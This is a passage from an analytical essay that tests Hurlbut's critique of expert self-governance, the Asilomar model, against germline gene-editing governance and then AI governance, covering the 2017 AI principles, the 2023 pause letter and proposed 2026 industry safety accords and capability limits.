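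Four days after the news, Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha (2018) wrote in *The Chinese gene-editing experiment was an outrage. The scientific community shares blame* that nothing like a societal consensus had emerged, "yet the research races ahead." They accepted that the experiment was irresponsible and medically pointless, but in a passage excerpted in KFF Health News' *Perspectives*, they asked readers to scrutinize the international scientific context as well. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*, described some of that context. He Jiankui had been invited to speak at several meetings on gene editing, including some on the ethics of changing the germline, and he cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies in support of his experiment. He also claimed that leading American and British scientists had influenced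 him, although he was facing worldwide condemnation and had an obvious reason to share the blame.

The strongest evidence for shared responsibility comes from Greely, who otherwise favors the rogue-scientist reading. Greely lists seven academics who said they had talked with He Jiankui about editing human embryos and had discouraged him. Several suspected that he might go ahead, and a few knew about the pregnancies months before the announcement, but none disclosed what they knew or suspected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford scientist, considered telling someone but did not know whom to tell. So people were willing to state the norm in private, but nobody had a duty to report a violation or a place to report one.

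Hurlbut is one of the seven. He and his father, William Hurlbut, an ethicist at Stanford, had both talked with He Jiankui beforehand and say they discouraged him. Greely does not specify how much either of them knew. Like the five scientists, the two ethicists raised no public alarm. Hurlbut's involvement extends the blame beyond laboratory scientists, but it does not refute the case for shared blame.

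The births are a weaker test of Hurlbut's theory than both sides suggest. They show that scientists' statements could not control a determined individual, but Hurlbut's main complaint is that scientists control the questions. A more democratic debate would not have stopped someone who was hiding his work either. The summit organizers' next steps bear more directly on Hurlbut's complaint.

### "Whether" and "how"

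The organizers closed the Hong Kong summit by saying that clinical trials of germline editing were still too risky, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward them, meaning the steps from laboratory research to use in patients. Their criteria included standards for evidence, practitioner competence and professional behavior, as well as attention to societal effects. They did not repeat that a broad societal consensus had to come first. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* calls the language softer than that of 2015.

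Greely noticed the omission too. He thought people could easily take the statement to mean that the public might comment but scientists would decide. He wanted scientific leaders to say plainly that the decision ultimately belongs to societies. His criticism carries weight because he does not share Hurlbut's doubts about the technology and considers the case for germline editing strong in a few applications, if it proves safe.

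In *Ask whether, not how* (*Nature*, January 2019), Hurlbut argued that scientific leaders had pushed aside the question of whether it is ever acceptable to engineer children who will pass the changes on. He thought that question belonged to all of humanity, because the answer could alter the relations between parent and child, physician and patient, and state and citizen. He and Greely later debated the ethics of CRISPR in writing on the website Pairagraph. In 2019, Greely held that the public must accept the technology before anyone uses it to make babies. Hurlbut goes further and wants the public to decide what the debate is about before scientists draw up a plan for it to accept.

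*Gene Editing* (2021), the most direct reply, argues that people need a model of responsible clinical use before they can judge whether such use is desirable. The Hastings Center published the opposite view, that the first question is whether altering future generations is acceptable, and that how to do so responsibly is a derivative question.

Both sides have a point. Someone who objects to any deliberate change in a child's inheritance can decide without seeing a trial protocol, but someone whose answer depends on the disease, the alternatives and the size of the risk needs one. However, a detailed pathway is also a working plan, and it is harder to reject once respected institutions have written it. Hurlbut's worry is therefore reasonable even if he is wrong about which question logically comes first.

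After the births, the US academies and the Royal Society set up an international commission on clinical germline editing. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha objected that the new agenda for global governance raised problems of framing and representation. They proposed that scientists continuously examine their own practices, together with scholars from other fields and representatives of varied social, political and religious backgrounds. In Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* (2020), the three also blamed elected representatives in the United States for mostly handing the task to the academies. That complaint implies that scientists did not seize the decision, because Congress willingly gave it to them.

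Other critics of the academies wanted a temporary global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. Several prominent scientists and bioethicists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for one in March 2019. Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that it would not have covered laboratory research or somatic editing. Greely dismissed such calls as partly political theater, because the earlier statements already amounted to a prohibition until certain conditions were met. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) doubted that either a moratorium or conventional law would work. They preferred an "informed adaptive consensus" built with the researchers, clinicians and others directly involved, an approach close to what Hurlbut opposes.

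Gregorowius and colleagues (2017), in *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing*, read the same history more hopefully. They take Asilomar and Napa as examples of how self-governance and public deliberation can together lead to regulation. This fits Asilomar, since the NIH based its 1976 guidelines on the scientists' rules, but it fits Napa less well because many countries had already banned the practice.

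Baltimore and Lovell-Badge make only modest claims for the summit statements. The 2015 statement gave the organizers a standard by which to judge He Jiankui, but it did not stop him, and scientists cannot monitor the whole world. The two know of no further attempts but are reluctant to credit the statements for that. They also defend revising the statements as knowledge and public attitudes change. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organizers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said that public debate was important for deciding whether anyone should use it. The organizers also called the price of somatic gene therapies unsustainable. Hurlbut and his co-authors had asked scientists to take up both subjects, but there is no evidence that their essays caused the change.

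### The Global Observatory

Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed their alternative in *Nature* in March 2018, eight months before the births became known. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes the plan as an international network of scholars and organizations, similar to those for human rights and climate change, that would start its deliberations from society's values rather than a research agenda. It also notes that many scientists had already called for more public input.

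Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha founded the Global Observatory for Genome Editing in 2020. The John Templeton Foundation's *Global Observatory for Gene Editing* describes three parts of the project: a clearinghouse that collects the range of responses to gene editing, meetings where people from different intellectual, cultural and spiritual traditions discuss the basis of their beliefs, and publications meant to influence the global conversation. The foundation granted the Observatory $2,001,376 for 2020 to 2023, according to Hurlbut's curriculum vitae. In April 2020 Hurlbut and Jasanoff presented the project to the World Health Organization's advisory committee on genome editing. The Observatory held its opening meeting that September, online because of the pandemic. In *Ethics First*, Jasanoff wrote that publics, not scientists, should deliberate on the purposes of scientific progress and set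 its limits.

During the academies' 2023 summit in London, the Observatory held a nearby evening event on social justice, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*. In May 2025 it held its own summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* reports that scientific presentations were in the minority, and that disability scholars, religious thinkers, lawyers, artists and campaigners also spoke. The organizers called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. Their *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* gives four principles for drafting it: begin with dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions, and rethink the limits of research.

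By 2026 the Observatory had produced meetings, essays and this proposal, but these had led to no known law, regulation or funding decision. The World Health Organization recommended an inclusive global dialogue in its 2021 framework, but many others had also been calling for one.

The obvious objection is that the Observatory has no authority, but its founders intended it to correct narrow expert debate, not to issue rules. Official bodies have not achieved much more. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, published in July 2026, calls global governance fragmented and largely voluntary. The World Health Organization's framework included a confidential way to report malpractice, which Porteus had lacked. It also included a review after three years, but none had appeared by the end of 2025.

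The lack of a stopping rule is a more serious problem. The Observatory is not attached to any legislature, so its discussions have no set point at which they lead to a decision. This weakens the defence one could offer that legislatures supply a stopping rule, as the German parliament did in 2011, and can reopen the matter later. Schutz (2025), in *Cosmopolitan bioethics under pressure*, examines the tension between scientific urgency and ethical deliberation. Delay does little harm when an intervention is still unsafe, as heritable editing is, but delaying somatic therapies can harm patients' health.

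It is also unclear who speaks for the public. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut had criticized public consultations for missing poor and marginalized people and for fixing the terms in advance. Yet the Observatory also chooses whom to invite, and its charter frames the discussion by starting from human dignity. At its 2025 summit, most of the speakers who discussed heritable editing emphasized its social and eugenic dangers. The Observatory has published disagreement, though. *Introducing Perspectives from the Global Observatory for Genome Editing* (Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues, 2025) presents essays by firm opponents of heritable editing alongside others that stress an ethical duty to widen access to genome editing. Inviting a range of views still does not give the Observatory a public mandate, and it has no method for obtaining one.

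### A wider guest list at Asilomar

Three months before the Observatory's summit, Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy held the anniversary conference at Asilomar, "The Spirit of Asilomar." Cobb, a zoologist and historian who took part, writes that a fifth of the roughly 300 participants were younger researchers. They started some of the most combative discussions, mostly about equity, access and the environment. The organizers also invited people from China and the Global South, who were absent in 1975, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops.

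GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement, signed by 49 organizations including GMWatch, that rejected the conference as a "closed-door event of screened participants." Several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but were not admitted. This is compatible with Cobb's account, since organizers can admit some critics and turn others away. The signatories' main demand, however, was that governments regulate biotechnology through bodies with political authority and financial independence.

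Inviting a wider range of people answers the complaint in *CRISPR Democracy* that Asilomar lacked diverse viewpoints, but it does not give those people any power. Making Science Public observes that at both conferences the public was mainly an audience, or a stakeholder to consult afterwards, and rarely had a say in what responsibility should mean or who could withhold consent.

The 2025 participants also did not debate human genetic engineering, whether by editing embryos or selecting them. Cobb says that this time the organizers did not intend the omission, and the discussions went elsewhere. Participants may have felt that germline editing already had its own summits. Hurlbut attributes such omissions to experts who control the agenda, but here a much more varied group left out the same question without being told to.

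## The argument applied to AI governance

Hurlbut appears to have published nothing on AI governance. His work on the Asilomar model concerns recombinant DNA, embryos, stem cells and gene editing, but other writers have applied it to AI. They had good reason to, because AI researchers had met at the conference's site, used its name and eventually followed its example by calling for a moratorium.

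### The 2017 principles and the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It held its Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017. In a short profile, *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Institute calls its conferences "invite-only". The attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn 2017) has fewer than 160 names, about as many people as attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting. The guests included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who have since led OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Musk also sponsored the conference, along with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Open Philanthropy Project and others.

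Before the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers collected opinions from published reports on AI, condensed them into a list of principles, surveyed the invitees and revised the list. At the conference, small groups suggested changes, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organizers then surveyed all the participants on every version. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

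The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The principles are voluntary, and anyone can sign them online. So far 5,720 people have signed. An apparently earlier count was 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. In 2018 the California legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution that imposed no duties.

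Under a 90% rule, slightly more than a tenth of the participants can block a principle, which favors wording that hardly anyone could object to. Principle 14, for example, is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. Nothing in the 2017 list is as specific as the 1975 scientists' instructions on which experiments needed an air lock, so a company can sign the list without changing what it does. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* makes the related objection that unless developers are open about their systems, the public has to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably.

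Six years later the Future of Life Institute used the principles to support a moratorium. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted principle 20, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and said this was not happening. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no major lab paused.

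In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff addressed whether anyone had done something similar before: "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA." They wrote that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and then speed up progress. Their answer does not mention Senator Kennedy's objections or the Cambridge moratorium. It is another example of "Asilomar-in-memory", used here to justify a new pause.

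But the letter itself fits the Asilomar model poorly. The biologists of 1974 asked for a moratorium on experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do. The 2023 letter came from the Institute's staff, who had consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and it asked a handful of companies to stop. If the companies refused, the staff wanted governments to impose the moratorium. They also called for new regulators, liability for harm and public tracking of large computing resources. Their statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" is close to Hurlbut's own view.

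### Blue and Hogan's three charges

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) is the fullest attempt to use Hurlbut's work to criticize the principles. They summarize Hurlbut as arguing that a democracy should shape its technologies around a shared idea of the public good and not leave the task to the people who stand to profit. They accuse the Institute of using the Asilomar model to promote longtermism, restrict public engagement and entrench industry's control of AI governance.

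Blue and Hogan use "longtermism" to mean a belief system focused on protecting people in the distant future from technological catastrophe. The evidence that the conference promoted it is mixed. Two of the five main sessions were about human-level AI and superintelligence, but a whole afternoon went to automation and incomes, and the principles also cover privacy, court decisions, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. None of the 23 principles mentions discrimination or bias, although Blue and Hogan count racism and sexism in automated systems among the well-documented harms of existing AI. This omission supports their claim better than the agenda does.

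Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and one of the signatories, had the same worry in 2017. He agreed with the principle that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's abilities, but told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him because it suggested an immediate danger of superhuman AI and distracted from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorism. The Institute published his objection next to the principle.

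Blue and Hogan's charge also suggests that experts pressed the question of human survival on a public with more immediate concerns. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans shared the worry. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and in a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls cannot show where the worry came from, and a decade of expert warnings may have helped create it. But if officials dropped the subject now, they would be overruling the public, as Hurlbut accuses the scientists of 1975 of doing.

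The breadth of the 2017 agenda is a deeper problem for the argument. Hurlbut and his co-authors fault the scientists of 1975 for limiting discussion to hazards they could assess. The AI researchers of 2017 discussed jobs, law, ethics and machines that nobody could yet build or test. Blue and Hogan notice this contrast but also object to the wider agenda, because it drew attention away from known harms. If experts are at fault whether their agenda is narrow or wide, the complaint is about who sets the agenda. That complaint is legitimate, but Blue and Hogan cannot support it by pointing to the topics discussed.

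Blue and Hogan's evidence on public engagement is stronger, although they make two factual mistakes. They write that more than 1,000 people attended, and they list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, among the absent. Conn puts her in the group photograph. The scholar Kate Crawford, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch also took part. The other five critics Blue and Hogan name, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, are not on the attendee list. Their main point still holds. The Institute wrote the first draft and chose who could amend it, and everyone else could only sign the result or decline to.

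To support the charge of industry control, Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for scientists and the public to agree on how to regulate it. Berg thus doubted that his own model would work in a field like AI. Most of the scientists he brought together in 1975 had public funding, and a delay meant losing priority to rivals. An AI company that delays can also lose customers and investors.

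Blue and Hogan do not show that the principles entrenched the companies' control, and they name no law or regulation that the principles displaced. They are more convincing when they argue that principles fail to restrain companies. Google dismissed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who studied the ethics of AI, despite the industry's professed commitment to ethics. Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, yet by 2023 the Institute itself was describing the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race."

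Blue and Hogan do not think wider consultation would be enough. They warn that engagement can become an end in itself and a substitute for political struggle. They want stronger powers to halt harmful uses of AI, and they want its profits transferred to the public. These demands go further than the Global Observatory's meetings on gene editing, and a legislature could enact them.

### What else people draw from 1975

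Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, took up the question in February 2025, at a session of the American Association for the Advancement of Science titled "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?" According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), she argued that Asilomar taught scientists to treat technical knowledge as the main thing needed to resolve controversies. She said this had worsened people's disaffection with science, because policies affect them deeply but they have little opportunity to shape those policies. This is close to Hurlbut's claim about "reactive distrust" and has the same weakness. Her examples of neglected issues, such as the consolidation of agriculture and the privatization of the public domain, are easier to apply to AI, where safety tests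 also can't settle who owns the most capable systems.

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser reach a similar recommendation from a different history, comparing recombinant DNA with nuclear weapons and the polygraph. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had become scarce, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to act. The inventors of the polygraph showed no such restraint. Courts largely kept the device out of trials, but by 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser think the same is happening with facial recognition, as police forces buy systems that no regulator has checked. In federal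 tests of nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms, almost all had large demographic disparities, with false matches a hundred times more common for West African men than for Eastern European men.

Aidinoff and Kaiser hold that scientists' self-policing of recombinant DNA research was a small part of a longer negotiation. The Cambridge review board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and other cities worked out their own rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that researchers cannot police themselves adequately, that oversight must extend beyond researchers, and that civil rights organizations must hold real power in recurring reviews. Hurlbut would welcome all of this. But if self-governance was only a small part of the negotiation, scientists never controlled the public's questions as firmly as he says, and AI developers may not either.

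Other people who work on AI policy think well of the 1975 conference. Grace's 2015 case study treats it as an example of people mitigating a risk before anyone had been hurt. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites it as proof that caution and progress can coexist. That is a fair use of the history, although the Cambridge companies also grew up under a local ordinance. Sundaram defends self-governance more modestly, as one tool among several. Hurlbut's critique hardly applies to this version unless self-governance keeps the other tools from being used, which he thinks happened after 1975.

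Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April to consider how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons. The organizers of the 1975 meeting kept military uses off the agenda, but the April meeting shows that experts can discuss them. The article opens with a decision made by a single company rather than an expert meeting. On April 7, Anthropic weighed the risk itself and restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

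### Two cases from late 2026

Nobody seems to have tested Hurlbut's five steps against the AI agreements of late 2026. The comparison below extends his argument to cases he has not discussed.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is December 31. Standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will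 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

The other case began when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits tied to a measure called perplexity (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

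| Step in Hurlbut's argument | The September accord | The proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Experts claim the duty to judge | Partly: company heads share it with the president | Yes: the labs would agree among themselves |
| They frame the problem as hazards they can assess | Yes: controls and audits | Yes: a score that labs calculate |
| They set other questions aside | Yes, in the points reported | Partly: never building superintelligence remains possible |
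| They describe law as late | No: the government chose voluntary rules | Not clearly |
| People remember a success | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The framing step of Hurlbut's argument fits the proposed limits best. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike the risk estimates of 1975, perplexity is an exact measurement, but we can still only guess how much danger a given perplexity represents.

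Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, noting that labs rarely release such data. But he objected that loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses much of what makes it capable. He added that labs could game the measure, and that a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, because a lab could make its model more capable there without lowering its loss.

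These objections are serious, and a competitor raised them publicly within days. On Hurlbut's view, though, the exchange is still about which instrument the experts should use. Someone who fears unemployment or the concentration of power has no reason to prefer one measure of loss to another.

Altman and Brockman did address whether to build superintelligence at all, saying they would rather never build it than give up human control. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit on gene editing did not go that far. But under Altman and Brockman's proposal, once a lab has adequate safeguards for passing a limit, it has no further reason to stop, even if most citizens do not want the technology.

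The accord raises the same problem in a different form. In the photo caption of Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stresses the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Auditors hired by the companies can help with that, but it isn't their job to determine whether the public shares the companies' intentions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public more information, covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. People need such information to make decisions about AI, but publishing it still leaves them as an audience, which is how Making Science Public describes the public's role at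 both Asilomar conferences.

The step about law fits AI worst. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Dworkin had similarly told the biologists that existing injury law applied to them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the United States will "stick to a self-regulatory framework." Elected officials chose that policy with the companies present, and the law was not lagging behind. Hurlbut can still object that the choice excluded everyone else, but he would then be criticizing the president as much as the experts.

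Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making the companies' promises in the framework binding, as the NIH did with the scientists' rules in 1976. The NIH could do so because it paid for the research. The White House does not pay for most of the work at these six companies, so it would need a new statute, an existing legal power or conditions in government contracts.
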